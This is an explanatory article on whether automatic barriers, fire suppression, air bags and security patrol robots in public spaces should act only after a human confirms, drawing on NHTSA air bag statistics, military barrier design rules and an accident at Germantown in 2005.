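# Barriers, fire suppression and robots that act without human confirmation in public spaces

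## What are these systems, and what does it mean to keep a human in the loop?

Automatic safety and security systems are machines that act on people, or on the space around them, when a sensor detects a danger. The most familiar example is the fire sprinkler. In the common type, a small glass bulb of liquid holds the water back at each sprinkler head. When a fire makes the air under the ceiling hot enough, the liquid expands and breaks the bulb, and water pours out of that head. Nobody approves the release or has a chance to refuse it, but someone closes the valve afterwards.

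A security robot on patrol usually works differently. At 445 Cleveland, a complex of about two hundred flats in south-west Atlanta, two four-legged robots patrol the car park and grounds after dark. The local start-up Undaunted supplies them. Its remote operators steer the robots, watch the camera pictures and talk to people through loudspeakers, according to iDNES.cz's *Už i pracovníky ostrahy nahrazují roboti. V Atlantě hlídkují robotičtí psi*, a Czech summary of a Reuters report from August 2026. Software flags suspicious activity. If a group in the car park ignores a request to leave, the operator can ring the police or pass the recording to the building's managers, but can do little else.

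Most of these machines are more complex than a sprinkler but simpler than a robot dog. They include bollards that rise out of the road, gates that come down at railway crossings, doors that lock, and systems that fill a room with gas or fog. For each one, somebody has to decide whether a person must agree before the machine acts and, if not, whether a person can still stop it.

### What the systems do to people

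For working out who should decide, grouping these systems by their effect on a person is more useful than grouping them by technology, because that effect determines how bad a mistake can get.

| Effect | Examples | What a mistake can do |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | Siren, strobe light, spoken order from a robot | Frighten people, empty a building for nothing, teach people to ignore the next warning |
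| Obstruct | Crossing gate, raised bollard, robot standing in a path | Delay an ambulance, block a way out |
| Confine | Doors that lock, gates that close on both sides of a railway track | Trap someone with the danger |
| Alter the air or visibility | Carbon dioxide discharge, security fog | Suffocate or disorient whoever is still in the room |
| Strike or hold | Barrier rising under a vehicle, robot pinning a person | Injure or kill |

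The same device can fit more than one of these rows. A bollard obstructs a driver who sees it in time but strikes one who is already on top of it. A device can also confine someone without a weapon. In May 2026, one of two men suspected of breaking into cars hid near a trash compactor at an Atlanta apartment building, and an Undaunted robot "kept the suspect at bay" until police came, in the words of Jalopnik's *Robot Dogs Corner Car Break-In Suspect In Apartment Trash Compactor*. Undaunted's robots are unarmed, but a man cornered by one may well feel held.

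A mistake often harms a bystander, meaning anyone the action may hurt who is not the source of the danger, such as a technician in a server room when the fire suppression system releases gas, or a cyclist behind the lorry that a barrier was meant to stop.

### One activation, step by step

A single activation has up to six steps. The system senses something, classifies it, decides on a response, warns, acts and finally releases.

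GE Lofts, another Atlanta complex with robot dogs, shows most of them. Cameras pick up movement at night and raise an alert. In FOX 5 Atlanta's *'It was pretty cool': Robotic dog chases intruder from Castleberry Hills apartments*, a resident says that a team of people then logs in to the camera system, verifies the alerts and sends a robot if something looks suspicious. Machines do the sensing and the first rough classification, while people check the classification and decide what to do. The warning comes through the robot's loudspeaker, the action is little more than the robot's approach, and release means that it walks away. Undaunted's founder, Bryan Dinner, described the same sequence to Hypepotamus, a site that covers Atlanta start-ups. He said the robot system notifies a remote team, which assesses the scene live and chooses what to do, and the operator can use the robot to deter an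 intruder "in under five minutes". That is fast enough for a trespasser but would be far too slow to stop a lorry.

A person can stand at any of the six steps, with a different job at each:

- **Sense.** A guard who spots the danger before the detector does can start the system by hand.
- **Classify.** Someone looks at the picture and says whether the smoke is steam, or whether the man at the car door owns the car.
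- **Decide.** Someone picks the response, including no response.
- **Warn.** A pause between the siren and the action gives bystanders time to leave, and it gives a supervisor time to call the thing off.
- **Act.** Someone can stop or reverse the movement, provided it is slow enough.
- **Release.** Someone lowers the barrier, opens the doors or airs the room. The harm from gas or a locked door grows with every minute, so a slow release can turn a small error into a serious one.

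A sprinkler's glass bulb is both sensor and trigger, and it responds only to temperature, so a person cannot intervene between detection and the release of water. In other systems, designers can choose whether to allow a person to intervene before the system acts.

### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and lawyers describe the person's position by reference to a control loop, the cycle from sensor to action and back.

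A *human in the loop* means that the system cannot act until a person confirms the action. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the *human out of the loop*, the system acts by itself and nobody can intervene in time. A control room may have a stop button and a person beside it, but if the barrier finishes rising before that person understands what is happening, the human is out of the loop, even if the manual describes the system differently.

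*Confirmation* is a person's decision, before the system acts, that the action should go ahead. *Override* is a person's power to prevent, stop or reverse an action the system has chosen. If the person does nothing, because he is asleep, on the telephone or unsure, a system that requires confirmation will not act, while one that only allows override will carry on. A designer choosing between the two is therefore deciding what the system should do when the person fails to respond.

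Such a system can fail in two ways. A *false activation* occurs when it acts without a real threat or fire, and a *missed activation* occurs when it fails to act on a real one. Requiring a person to confirm each action reduces false activations but increases missed ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that a detector raises 100 false alerts a year and overlooks 2% of real threats. The person confirming its alerts approves 10% of the false ones, and wrongly refuses or answers too late in 5% of the real cases it detects. False activations fall from 100 to 10 a year, while missed activations rise from 2% to 6.9% of real threats (2% plus 5% of the remaining 98%). Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of failure does. It also depends on whether the person actually checks the alerts, because someone who approves every one prevents no false activations and still delays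 the response.

An *interlock* is a control that physically or electrically blocks an action until a stated condition is met, without needing anyone's attention. A presence sensor uses a loop in the road, a radar or a light beam to detect someone or something in the danger zone. An interlock may, for instance, prevent a bollard from rising while a presence sensor registers a car above it. An engineer chose that condition in advance, so the interlock does not put a human in the loop, though it may well prevent more injuries than a human in the loop would.

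The *safe state* is the condition a system falls into when power, sensors or communications fail. Whether it is safe depends on who or what is being protected, since a door that unlocks in a power cut lets people out but leaves valuables unsecured. The safe state is especially important under remote supervision, because the operator is in the loop only while the connection holds. An operator in Bogotá, Colombia, watches the robot at 445 Cleveland and must deploy it, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *AI-powered crimefighting dog 'Beth' patrols Atlanta apartment complex*. Engineers at Knightscope, a Californian maker of wheeled patrol robots, had expected mobile networks to be available round the clock but met outages even in large cities, according to Donaldson's *Knightscope K5 robot*.

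### What security robots do in practice

In 2025 and 2026, security robots mostly watched and talked, and people decided how to respond. In March, WSB-TV (2026) broadcast footage of an Undaunted robot coming upon two teenagers who were looking into parked cars. A voice from the loudspeaker said, "This area is restricted. Move away! Get back!" and the teenagers ran. Dinner told the station that a person is speaking through every robot.

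A trial at Terminal Bersepadu Selatan, a large bus station in Kuala Lumpur, divides the work in much the same way. The robot there went on its first public patrol on 19 June 2026. When it detects an unattended bag or someone smoking, it alerts a controller, who assesses the scene, speaks to passengers through the robot or sends the nearest guard, according to the chairman of the terminal's security company in The Straits Times' *Robot security guard reports for duty at KL’s bus terminal*. Police use robots for more than patrols. More than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams in the United States and Canada have Spot, the four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, according to company data reported in Bloomberg's *Boston Dynamic Robot Dogs Increasingly Used By Police Departments* (2025). *Regulating Police Robots* (2023) lists force among current uses "in rare instances".

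An April 2026 opinion piece in the Observer generalizes this practice into a worldwide rule that robots observe and humans decide. That is about right for who sends the guards or calls the police, but some robots do more than observe. One of the article's own examples is a robot that directs traffic at a junction in Wuhu, China.

The bigger gap in human control is movement. Donaldson describes Knightscope's K5 as a 420-pound (190 kg) robot that travels at up to 3 miles an hour and steers itself among pedestrians by laser and sonar. Clients can order it to park, so a human is on the loop at best. In 2016 a Knightscope robot at a shopping centre in Silicon Valley rolled over the foot of a 16-month-old boy. The company maintained that the robot had veered to avoid him and that he ran backwards into it, according to 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting*. The incident happened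 during ordinary driving and involved no operator's decision about a security threat.

Reports also differ on how much the robots do on their own. Robotics and Automation News (2026) wrote that the patrol systems involved in the May 2026 arrest in Atlanta "responded automatically". Dinner told WSB-TV that human pilots control the robots, and the Atlanta police confirmed that officers had spoken with a robot's operator to identify the suspect. Jalopnik found it clear that a human was speaking but unclear whether the robot was walking by itself. The police statement is the best evidence because it comes from neither the vendor nor a second-hand summary, but it establishes only that a human spoke with officers, not how the robot moved. "Human-controlled" can mean that a person steers the robot or only that a person tells it to start.

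In DeKalb County, next to Atlanta, apartment owners keep and run the patrol robots, and authorised police staff can open the live feeds only during qualifying incidents, according to WSB-TV's *DeKalb County Police use security robots to assist in murder investigations* (2026).

It is hard to establish how many such robots are at work. Proof News, a non-profit outlet, searched news reports and contacted contract holders, and found at least 21 security robot deployments in the United States since 2015, of which at least 13 had ended. 404 Media published the results, and Iowa Public Radio's *The rise and fall of AI-assisted robot guards and cops* (2026) reported the count on 19 August 2026. Most of the cancelled deployments were Knightscope's. Undaunted, meanwhile, was growing fast. In the spring it told Urbanize Atlanta that it had nearly 90 robots, and by late October it had 134 in the city's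 apartment complexes, according to 95.5 WSB's *Robot dog helps lead police to arrest metro Atlanta murder suspect* (2026). The Proof News and Undaunted figures are not directly comparable, because Proof News counted programmes rather than individual robots. Its count is also a minimum, because two of Undaunted's clients alone account for eleven properties.

One young company in one city is thin evidence that robots with a person behind them succeed where self-driving ones fail. Still, Knightscope seems to be moving toward combining robots with people. It bought a guard company in 2026, and in November its executives told analysts how they would combine robots with traditional guarding (Bosch, 2026, *Knightscope Details K7 Rollout Plans, Security Integration Challenges*).

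Most of the figures on whether these robots reduce crime come from the people selling them. Dinner claims that burglaries at 445 Cleveland stopped, vehicle thefts fell by 75% and car break-ins fell by 65%. The complex has two hundred flats, so these percentages may reflect only a handful of cases. National Geographic (2021) repeated Knightscope's best-known claim, that crime reports fell 46% and arrests rose 27% after police in Huntington Park, California, deployed one of its robots in 2019. Knightscope (2021) published a baseline of 48 crime or incident reports and 11 arrests around one park in the second half of 2018, so the changes amount to about 22 fewer reports and three more arrests. A before-and-after comparison at one park cannot separate the robot's effect from that of anything else that changed that year.

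Independent accounts are less favorable. The city of Dublin, Ohio, ended a planned two-year Knightscope pilot in under ten months, and its spokeswoman told Proof News that the robot had not identified any criminal incidents. At San Antonio's airport, a robot on a one-month test struggled to navigate and to respond to door alarms. Salem, Oregon, had three robots from another maker, Daxbot, patrol a car park for three months. Complaints there are well down since the trial ended, but the police cannot tell whether the robots or new traffic-calming devices caused the drop. The robots can record evidence that is useful after a crime, as in DeKalb County, where a robot's close-up photograph helped police arrest a murder suspect.

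A person still makes the decision in most robot patrols, while a sprinkler acts without one, and people disagree about whether other machines should work like the patrols or the sprinkler. Those who would let the machine act point out that people are slow and make mistakes. A fire grows while someone studies a screen, and an operator who has seen a hundred false alerts may approve the next one without checking it, or dismiss a real one. Fear can also stop people from acting, and the manager of 445 Cleveland told Reuters that his human guards had been afraid to approach the groups in the car park. Those who want confirmation reply that machines misread situations. The Observer article gives the example of a person lying on the pavement at 3 a.m., who could be an assault victim, unconscious or drunk, and would look the same to a camera in each case. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George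 Mason University, told Proof News that AI decision systems can perform "miserably" in situations outside their training data. Nobody can question a machine at a hearing or dismiss it when it makes a mistake, either.

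## When does waiting for a person cost more than a false activation?

People disagree about whether the machine should act at once or wait for someone to check, partly because they make different guesses about how often an alarm is true, how much harm occurs during a delay, and how badly the machine hurts bystanders. With estimates of these, they can settle a good part of the argument by calculation.

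Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed choosing between a human and an automatic detector by expected value, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Their method needs the rates of misses and false alarms for both the human and the detector, the value of each right or wrong decision, and the probability of a failure. At a security barrier, a person usually checks the detector's alarm instead of replacing the detector, so the method still works but must compare the detector alone with the same detector checked by a person.

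### Deriving the rule

Suppose a detector has raised an alarm and the system has not yet acted. Let p be the chance that the alarm is true, A the harm the system averts by acting at once on a true alarm, and B the average harm an activation does to bystanders. A and B must be in the same unit, such as deaths. B will normally be a small fraction. For example, if one activation in a hundred kills a passer-by, B is 0.01.

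Acting at once averts A only when the alarm is true, but it puts bystanders at risk every time. Its expected benefit is therefore pA − B. Doing nothing has a benefit of zero, so acting at once beats doing nothing when

pA > B.

Now put a guard between the alarm and the action. She passes a share s of the true alarms and a share f of the false ones. The danger keeps developing while she looks at the screen, so an action she approves averts less harm, A′ instead of A. The system now acts on a fraction ps + (1 − p)f of all alarms, and the expected benefit of confirmation is

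psA′ − B[ps + (1 − p)f].

Confirmation beats acting at once when this is larger than pA − B. Collecting the B terms on one side gives

B[p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)] > p(A − sA′).

The square bracket is the share of alarms that the guard refuses, real ones by mistake and false ones correctly. Each refusal spares bystanders an average harm of B. The right-hand side is the protection lost because of the check. Since A − sA′ equals (1 − s)A plus s(A − A′), this loss has two parts. The first comes from real alarms she refuses, and the second from real alarms she approves late.

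Even if waiting for confirmation passes this test and is better than acting at once, it may still do more harm than good. In that case, the system should not act at all.

### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. A barrier protects a pedestrian street, and one vehicle passage in a million is an attack. The detector catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm once in 10,000 passages. A million passages produce on average 0.99 true alarms and about 100 false ones, so p, the probability that an alarm is true, is 0.99 divided by 100.99, or about 1%.

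About 99 of every 100 alarms are false even if the detector errs only once in 10,000 passages, because harmless vehicles outnumber attackers by a million to one. At that ratio, the detector raises about 100 false alarms for every attack. The share of passages that are attacks is called the base rate. Someone who reads "catches 99% of attacks" in a brochure and treats each alarm as 99% certain has ignored it.

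Suppose that acting at once on a real attack averts 10 deaths (A = 10) and acting after the guard's check averts 6 (A′ = 6). Suppose also that she confirms 90% of true alarms (s = 0.9) and 5% of false ones (f = 0.05). The table gives the net deaths averted per million passages for four values of B.

| Bystander deaths per activation (B) | Act at once | Wait for confirmation | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
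| 0.01 | 8.9 | 5.3 | Act at once |
| 0.048 | 5.1 | 5.1 | No real difference |
| 0.2 | −10.3 | 4.2 | Wait for confirmation |
| 1 | −91.1 | −0.5 | Do nothing |

Waiting for the guard leads to more deaths than it prevents when B is below about 0.048, or roughly one bystander death in every 21 activations. From there until B reaches about 0.9, she saves more lives than the delay loses. Beyond 0.9, even the few false alarms she lets through do more harm than the barrier prevents.

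The guard's delay accounts for 3.6 of the 4.6 lives lost per real alarm (10 minus 0.9 times 6), and her wrong refusals account for the other 1. If she decided instantly but made the same mistakes, the switching point would fall from 0.048 to about 0.010. A designer who wants a human in the loop should therefore look for ways to give the guard more time, such as moving the detector further up the road, before trying to reduce her refusals of real alarms, now one in ten.

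The base rate matters just as much. If attacks were ten times rarer, the switching point would drop to about 0.005, and a barrier with B = 0.01 would need a person to confirm activation. If the detector raised ten times fewer false alarms, the switching point would rise to about 0.47, and the machine should act alone even at B = 0.2. So it may be right to let a barrier act alone outside a building that faces a specific threat, but to require confirmation for the same barrier with the same guard on an ordinary shopping street.

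The values of s and f are the weakest part of the example. They have to come from measuring real operators, and they may change with p, since guards may grow careless when nearly every alarm is false.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats p as known. For common events such as kitchen fires, an engineer can estimate p reasonably well from past alarms, but this rarely works for attacks. If a site has logged ten million passages without an attack, an engineer can conclude only, with 95% confidence, that the attack rate is below about three in ten million. With the other figures of the example unchanged, the switching point could lie anywhere between zero and about 0.014. A barrier with B = 0.01 falls inside that range, so the calculation gives no answer for it. An owner can run a new barrier with confirmation for some months and log the false alarms. This provides one of the two numbers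 needed to estimate p, but the number of attacks remains a guess.

Some false alarms are deliberate. Teenagers may discover that driving a car fast at the detector raises the barrier. If pranks add another 100 false alarms per million passages, p halves and the switching point falls to about 0.024. An attacker can do more harm than a prankster by triggering the barrier when the street is full, which raises B, or by setting off an alarm to drive a crowd out of a building. A guard may recognise the trick, but an attacker may also use repeated false alarms to wear her down before the real attack. However, attackers may stay away from a barrier that they know will act at once, and alarm records don't include this benefit.

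The rule is applied to each alarm separately, but one false activation can affect how people respond to the next. People who have walked out of a building for nothing five times may stay at their desks the sixth time. Where protection depends on the public moving, repeated false activations reduce A. They can also raise B, because bystanders who no longer believe the siren do not step back from the machine. Confirmation limits this loss of trust by making false activations rarer, a benefit the formula leaves out. In the example, it cuts false activations from 100 to 5 per million passages.

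A single value for B also doesn't show how the harm builds up over time. A steel plate that rises under a car does its damage within a second or so, and no later override can undo it. A gate across an empty road does almost no harm in the first half-minute. For the gate, it may be best to use an option the formula leaves out, in which the machine acts at once and a person then checks the alarm and releases the gate if it was false. This arrangement, with the human on the loop, keeps nearly all of A and removes most of B, but only if somebody is there who can release the gate quickly.

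The formula also leaves out who gets hurt. If a company installs a barrier to protect its lobby, the people in the lobby gain A while cyclists on the road outside bear B. The company therefore has an incentive to underestimate B.

### Can lives saved make up for a bystander's death?

Some people would reject this comparison of harms even if the estimates were accurate. A pedestrian crushed by a barrier did nothing wrong, never agreed to the risk, and gains nothing from the survival of ten strangers. Surgeons aren't allowed to kill one patient to give organs to five others, even though more people would live. On this view, people have a right not to be harmed that benefits to others cannot override, and an owner who lets a machine act without human confirmation has ignored that right.

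Defenders of the calculation answer that the surgeon picks a victim and uses his death to save the others, whereas the barrier's designer does neither. She chooses a general policy before anyone knows who will be standing where. Everyone on the street faces some risk from attackers and some from the barrier. If automatic action lowers the total, it makes everyone safer in advance, including the person who is later harmed. We accept similar reasoning when ambulances run red lights. Waiting for confirmation also harms people who did not consent to the risk.

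This answer works well when the same people carry both risks, but not for the cyclists outside the lobby. One fix is to apply pA > B to each group separately and reject any system that leaves an identifiable group worse off. Another is to keep a single sum but multiply B by a weight, on the ground that causing a death with one's own machine is worse than failing to prevent one. In the example with B = 0.01, a weight of about 5 is enough to change the answer from acting at once to waiting for confirmation. The group test seems preferable because nobody can say why the weight should be 5 rather than 2 or 20. An infinite weight would settle the question, but it would rule out every powered barrier that could ever kill someone, including those that wait for confirmation, since the guard also passes some false alarms.

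### Warning first

The discussion so far has assumed that the machine either acts fully or does nothing. It could instead respond in stages, from warning to obstruction to force, with stronger grounds required at each stage. Road barriers already do a simple version of this by flashing their lights for a few seconds before they rise.

A warning lowers B in two ways. It gives bystanders a chance to move, so any activation that follows hurts fewer of them. It also ends many false alarms, because the speeding driver sees the lights and brakes, and the remaining alarms are much more likely to be real. In Atlanta, the loudspeaker order sent two teenagers running, which ended the encounter before anyone had to consider a stronger step.

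In the dangerous version of the invented barrier, with B = 0.2, acting at once causes about 10 more deaths per million passages than it prevents, while confirmation saves about 4 lives. Suppose the barrier gives a short warning before it rises, and 90 of the 100 false alarms end during the warning. Suppose also that bystanders who step back bring B down to 0.05, and that the lost seconds cut the deaths averted in a real attack from 10 to 8. The barrier then rises for about 11 alarms per million passages, and p when it rises is 9% instead of 1%. If the warning itself hurts nobody, the barrier averts 7.9 deaths and causes about 0.5, for a net saving of 7.4 lives.

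That is better than the guard managed. If she checked the alarm during the warning, with the same error rates and no further delay, the net saving would fall slightly, to 7.1, because she would still refuse one real attack in ten and would have few false alarms left to stop. She could be more useful with an override that she uses only when she is sure, for instance when she sees a child on the plate.

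All this assumes that attackers ignore the warning and everyone else obeys it. A determined driver may accelerate when the lights start to flash. Deaf people may not hear a siren, and a crowd may run the wrong way. In some emergencies, there is also no time for a warning.

### What car air bags show

An air bag deploys without confirmation from the people in the car because there is no time to ask them. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which writes the American safety standards for cars, has published figures on both the people air bags save and the people they kill. Few other devices that act without human confirmation have both figures from a public body.

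When sensors register a sharp frontal deceleration, a control module decides whether the crash is severe enough to deploy the air bag. If it is, the module fires a propellant or opens a cylinder of compressed gas, and the bag bursts through a cover in the steering wheel or dashboard. *An Evaluation of the 1998-1999 Redesign of Frontal Air Bags* (Kahane, 2006) gives the time to full deployment as less than 50 milliseconds. In a 30 mph (48 km/h) crash into a rigid barrier, unbelted occupants begin to fly out of their seats soon after that. No person could notice an alarm that quickly. Waiting for confirmation would therefore reduce A′ to zero, so the decision depends only on whether pA is larger than B.

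The sum of pA over all deployments is the number of lives saved, and the sum of B is the number of people killed. NHTSA's *Counts of Frontal Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons* (2009) reports that frontal air bags had saved 28,244 people and killed 296 by 1 January 2009, or about 95 saved for each person killed. The dead were 191 children, 92 adult drivers and 13 adult passengers. More recent estimates of lives saved are higher, as expected after more years of use. NHTSA's *Lives Saved in 2017 by Restraint Use and Minimum-Drinking-Age Laws* (2019) credits frontal air bags with saving 2,790 people aged 13 and over in that year, and NHTSA now claims more than 50,000 lives saved over 30 years.

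Nobody can identify the particular people whom air bags saved, so NHTSA calculates their number using ratings of how effective the bags are. NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations*, a 2010 review of the problem, puts the reduction in a driver's risk of death at 11% across all crashes. The death total counts only individual cases in which investigators confirmed that the air bag caused the fatal injury. According to Kahane, these were crashes with a change in speed below 25 mph that the victim should otherwise have survived. The total therefore leaves out deaths in harder crashes to which the bag contributed, as well as injuries that did not kill. These omissions hardly matter to the overall verdict, because even if the true number of deaths were ten times higher, air bags would still have saved more than nine people for each one they killed.

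Early air bags failed the same test for children. Kahane reports that they significantly increased the overall risk of death for children up to 12. Between 1990 and 2003, 351 children died in frontal crashes in seats with a first-generation air bag. In 146 of these cases, or 42%, the air bag caused the death in an otherwise survivable crash. The comparable figure for drivers was 78 of 29,361 deaths. In November 1996 NHTSA admitted to "a serious dilemma". It estimated that air bags had by then saved 1,500 drivers and killed 19, while on the passenger side they had saved 164 people and killed 32, of whom 31 were children. A single total for everyone in the car would have shown a large benefit and hidden the harm to children, which is a practical reason for testing each group separately.

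Ricardo Martinez, a physician who ran NHTSA at the time, later described the problem by asking, "What do you do when life-saving equipment turns out to be life-taking?" He recalled that his priority was to do no harm. In practice, the agency left air bags in cars and worked on reducing B.

It helped that the cause was fairly clear. The federal test required the bag to protect an unbelted adult dummy in a 30 mph crash into a barrier, which made sense in the early 1980s, when fewer than 15% of people wore a belt. Stopping an unbelted adult takes a lot of gas very quickly, and the bag came out with enough force to kill anyone within the first two or three inches of its path. A baby in a rear-facing seat was always close to the bag, and older children slid toward it when the driver braked before the crash. Of the 183 children whom passenger air bags had killed by 2009, 115 were unrestrained or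 wrongly restrained in a car that braked before impact. Laboratory simulations in the 1970s had already shown that a bag could harm someone very close to it, but forecasts misjudged the balance of benefit and harm. Kahane notes that analyses in the 1970s and 1980s expected air bags to do far more good than harm for almost every group except infants. An estimate of B made before the public encounters a system can be badly wrong for the people most exposed to it.

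In March 1997 NHTSA allowed manufacturers to use a gentler test, and most quickly removed some of the propellant from their air bags. Peak pressure in the bags fell by an average of 13%, and the pressure rose more slowly. Kahane compared cars certified under the two tests over the same years, 1998 to 2003. Air bags killed 353 children per billion vehicle-years in the older designs and 62 in the newer ones, a fall of 83%. In the newer designs, a front-seat child's overall risk of death in a frontal crash was 45% lower. The estimated change in risk for drivers was zero, with a margin from 5% lower to 4% higher.

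NHTSA had expected a worse tradeoff. It had predicted that air bag deaths among children aged 1 to 12 would fall by 44%, and that deaths among unbelted adults might rise by as much as 16%. The comparison is imperfect because some cars that passed the new test had unchanged air bags, but that would tend to make the redesign look less effective than it was. For well over a decade, engineers had treated the air bags' force as necessary for protection, but a good part of it turned out to add no protection.

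Parents also changed their habits. In surveys cited by NHTSA, the share who thought the front seat of a car with a passenger air bag was safe for children of 8 or under fell from 78% in 1996 to 18% in 2002. In crash records from Florida, Maryland and Utah, the share of children up to age 3 riding in front fell from 26% in 1995 to 8% in 2001. Kahane's 83% figure largely excludes this shift because it compares designs within the same years. When he included both changes by comparing the newer designs with the older ones as people used them before 1998, the rate was 93% lower.

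Manufacturers began to phase in a further generation of "advanced" air bags in September 2003. These use sensors in the seat to recognise a child or someone sitting too close, and either do not inflate or inflate with less force. In effect, each has an interlock and a graded response that needs no extra time, because only the force varies. By the end of 2008, NHTSA had confirmed no child deaths caused by air bags in cars of model year 2004 or later. Confirmed air bag deaths of all kinds had fallen from 52 in 1997 to one in 2008. Those figures are weak evidence about the danger of defective parts, and NHTSA now warns that substandard replacement inflators have killed people in the United States.

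From 1995, NHTSA let manufacturers fit an on-off switch for the passenger air bag in pickup trucks and other vehicles without a usable back seat. From 1998, it also let dealers add switches to other cars if the owner had an approved reason. The driver can look at who is in the passenger seat and decide before setting off, with plenty of time to think, but someone has to remember to turn the air bag back on when the next passenger is an adult.

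## How do automatic barriers injure bystanders, and what prevents it?

An active vehicle barrier is a powered barrier, such as a rising bollard, steel plate or net, that can close a road to vehicles. It has to be strong enough to stop a driver who is determined to get through, and it hits an innocent driver just as hard. The Department of Energy's *Operating Experience Summary* (2009), a safety bulletin for the department's sites, describes a case of each. In March 2006, a pop-up barrier at Davis-Monthan Air Force Base in Arizona stopped a car trying to enter at 50 mph (80 km/h) and injured the two people inside, who were armed and drunk. In December 2008, automatic barriers on a dam road in Colorado, designed to rise only for large trucks and other threatening vehicles, came up under a passenger car. Traffic was moving at 5 mph, but the impact set off the car's air bags and injured the driver.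 According to the bulletin, someone might have died at a higher speed.

### From the button to the barrier

A barrier at a guarded gate usually has two speeds. In daily use, a guard raises and lowers it over several seconds. In an emergency, a separate button raises it at full speed, in as little as a second. To protect other drivers, traffic signals should turn yellow and then red before the barrier moves, and a presence sensor should keep the barrier from rising if a vehicle is on top of it.

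The Department of Defense's *UFC 4-022-01* (2017), which governs the design of gates at American military bases, requires designers to allow at least 3 seconds for the guard to react, at least 4 seconds for the signals to clear the road, and at least 2 seconds for the barrier to rise. They must place the barrier far enough down the road that an attacker cannot reach it in those 9 seconds.

Barrier plans must account for several attacks, including one in which guards turn a driver away at the identity check and he accelerates past them. He starts at 25 mph (40 km/h) and gains 11.3 feet per second every second. This is how far he travels on a straight, level road.

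| Stage | Time since the threat was detected | Attacker's distance | Attacker's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard has reacted | 3 s | 161 ft (49 m) | 48 mph |
| Signals have finished | 7 s | 534 ft (163 m) | 79 mph |
| Barrier is up | 9 s | 788 ft (240 m) | 94 mph |

The four seconds of signals give ordinary drivers time to cross or stop before the barrier moves. At a steady 25 mph, a car covers about 147 feet (45 m) in that time, so any driver closer than that gets across. Drivers farther away have room to stop, since one who reacts in a second and a half and then brakes at a moderate 11 feet per second squared needs about 116 feet.

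A four-second delay can be too short at 40 mph. A car travels 235 feet in that time but needs 244 feet to stop, so a driver about 240 feet away can neither pass the barrier in time nor stop before it. The Department of Defense therefore warns that barriers on roads with speed limits above 30 mph may need a longer delay.

The attacker gets those four seconds too, and because he is accelerating, he covers 373 feet in them instead of 147. To warn first without giving him an advantage, the owner needs enough road to make up for that distance.

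The rule on the delay has become stricter. The Department of Defense's *UFC 4-022-01* (2005) required a four-second delay only "where possible". The 2017 edition makes four seconds the minimum for barriers protected by signs and signals, although other approved layouts may use a different time. Two Navy engineers, Lynch and Heup, reported in *Introduction to Perimeter Security* (2024) that an update was under way. The Department of Defense's online list, *About the UFC Program*, includes documents from 2026 and still shows the 2017 edition as current.

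### A required human in the loop

Most barriers could operate without a guard. Radar or a loop in the road can trigger them when a vehicle is speeding or enters where it shouldn't, as the Department of Defense noted in 2005. But the 2017 criteria forbid automatic emergency activation because fast-rising barriers are dangerous and false alarms are likely. They allow sensors to alert the guard to a speeding or wrong-way car, but a person must press the button.

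The military uses an extra 365 feet (111 m) of road to give the guard three seconds to decide. If a sensor triggered the barrier the instant it detected the attacker, the sequence would take 6 seconds instead of 9, and the barrier could stand 423 feet from the check instead of 788. A city that wants to protect a shopping street seldom has the extra space.

Bases that are short of space can use other layouts. One replaces the signals with stop signs at the barrier where traffic is below 800 vehicles an hour in each lane. Every driver has to stop, so the yellow and red phases are unnecessary. Another puts two barriers in each lane and keeps at least one closed. A vehicle waits between them while guards shut the first and open the second.

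A normally closed barrier already blocks the road, so nobody has to decide to close it in an emergency. But it has to move for every vehicle it lets through, and each movement could hit somebody. A normally open barrier rarely moves, but it depends on somebody reacting within seconds. An owner therefore has to worry mainly about errors in routine movements with the first type and errors in emergency reactions with the second. The best-documented accidents involve normally closed barriers.

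Presence sensors help with both. Under the 2017 criteria, they must detect tall trucks, motorcycles and bicycles, and an emergency activation must not start while a sensor detects a vehicle. Where practical, designers should combine two technologies, such as a road loop and a light beam, in case one fails.

An attacker can exploit sensors that keep a barrier down while a vehicle is over them. If a single barrier spans several lanes, a vehicle stopped over the sensor in one lane can keep the whole barrier down. An attacker might also follow an innocent car so closely that the sensors never detect a gap. To prevent that, the Department of Defense says it may be necessary to raise the barrier as soon as the first vehicle is clear, even if a second has already entered the sensor's zone. The sensor cannot distinguish whether the second driver is a terrorist or a commuter who was following too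 closely.

### Germantown, 7 April 2005

The US Department of Energy fitted barriers at both entrances to its offices in Germantown, Maryland, after the attacks of September 2001. Its *Limited Scope Accident Investigation* (2005) describes an accident at the South Gate on a clear spring morning.

At about 10:14 a contractor's van carrying mail stopped at the guard booth. A guard checked the driver's badge, waved him on and pressed the green button to lower barrier 3. The van drove the 33 feet (10 m) from the booth and hit the barrier, which was still partly raised. The traffic gate's arm also came down on the van. The driver, who was wearing a seat belt, cut his forehead on the steering wheel, and workers needed a hydraulic jack to get the van off the barrier.

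Accounts differ on which way the barrier was moving. According to the 2009 bulletin, it came up when the guard had set it to go down. The investigators' chart of events shows it starting to lower. They tested the gate, found that a vehicle could reach the barrier before it had fully opened, and concluded that the equipment had operated as configured. Their version is more reliable because they examined the equipment, while the bulletin only summarises their work. But it does not explain why a technician who arrived after the crash found the "up" light on.

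If the investigators are right, the guard pressed the correct button but sent the driver off too soon. The barrier needed 4 to 6 seconds to open. A driver who set off as the guard pressed the button would have had to average less than 4 mph, or walking pace, over those 33 feet to arrive safely after 6 seconds.

The guards had learned this habit at the North Gate, where the barrier is more than twice as far from the booth and waving first usually worked. The only written procedure was for the North Gate. Both guards on duty had received about an hour's training on the barriers.

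The second safeguard was a set of safety loops, wires in the road that detect metal and were supposed to stop the barrier if a vehicle was near it. Tests after the crash found that none of the loops at the South Gate worked.

Each barrier originally had one loop, 81 inches (2 m) in front of it. A vehicle at 10 mph covers that distance in less than half a second. After a car struck a South Gate barrier in September 2004, the contractor added a second loop at each barrier, but nobody connected the new loops to the control box. At barrier 3, the first loop also had a switch in the wrong position, so it sent its signal only as the van left it.

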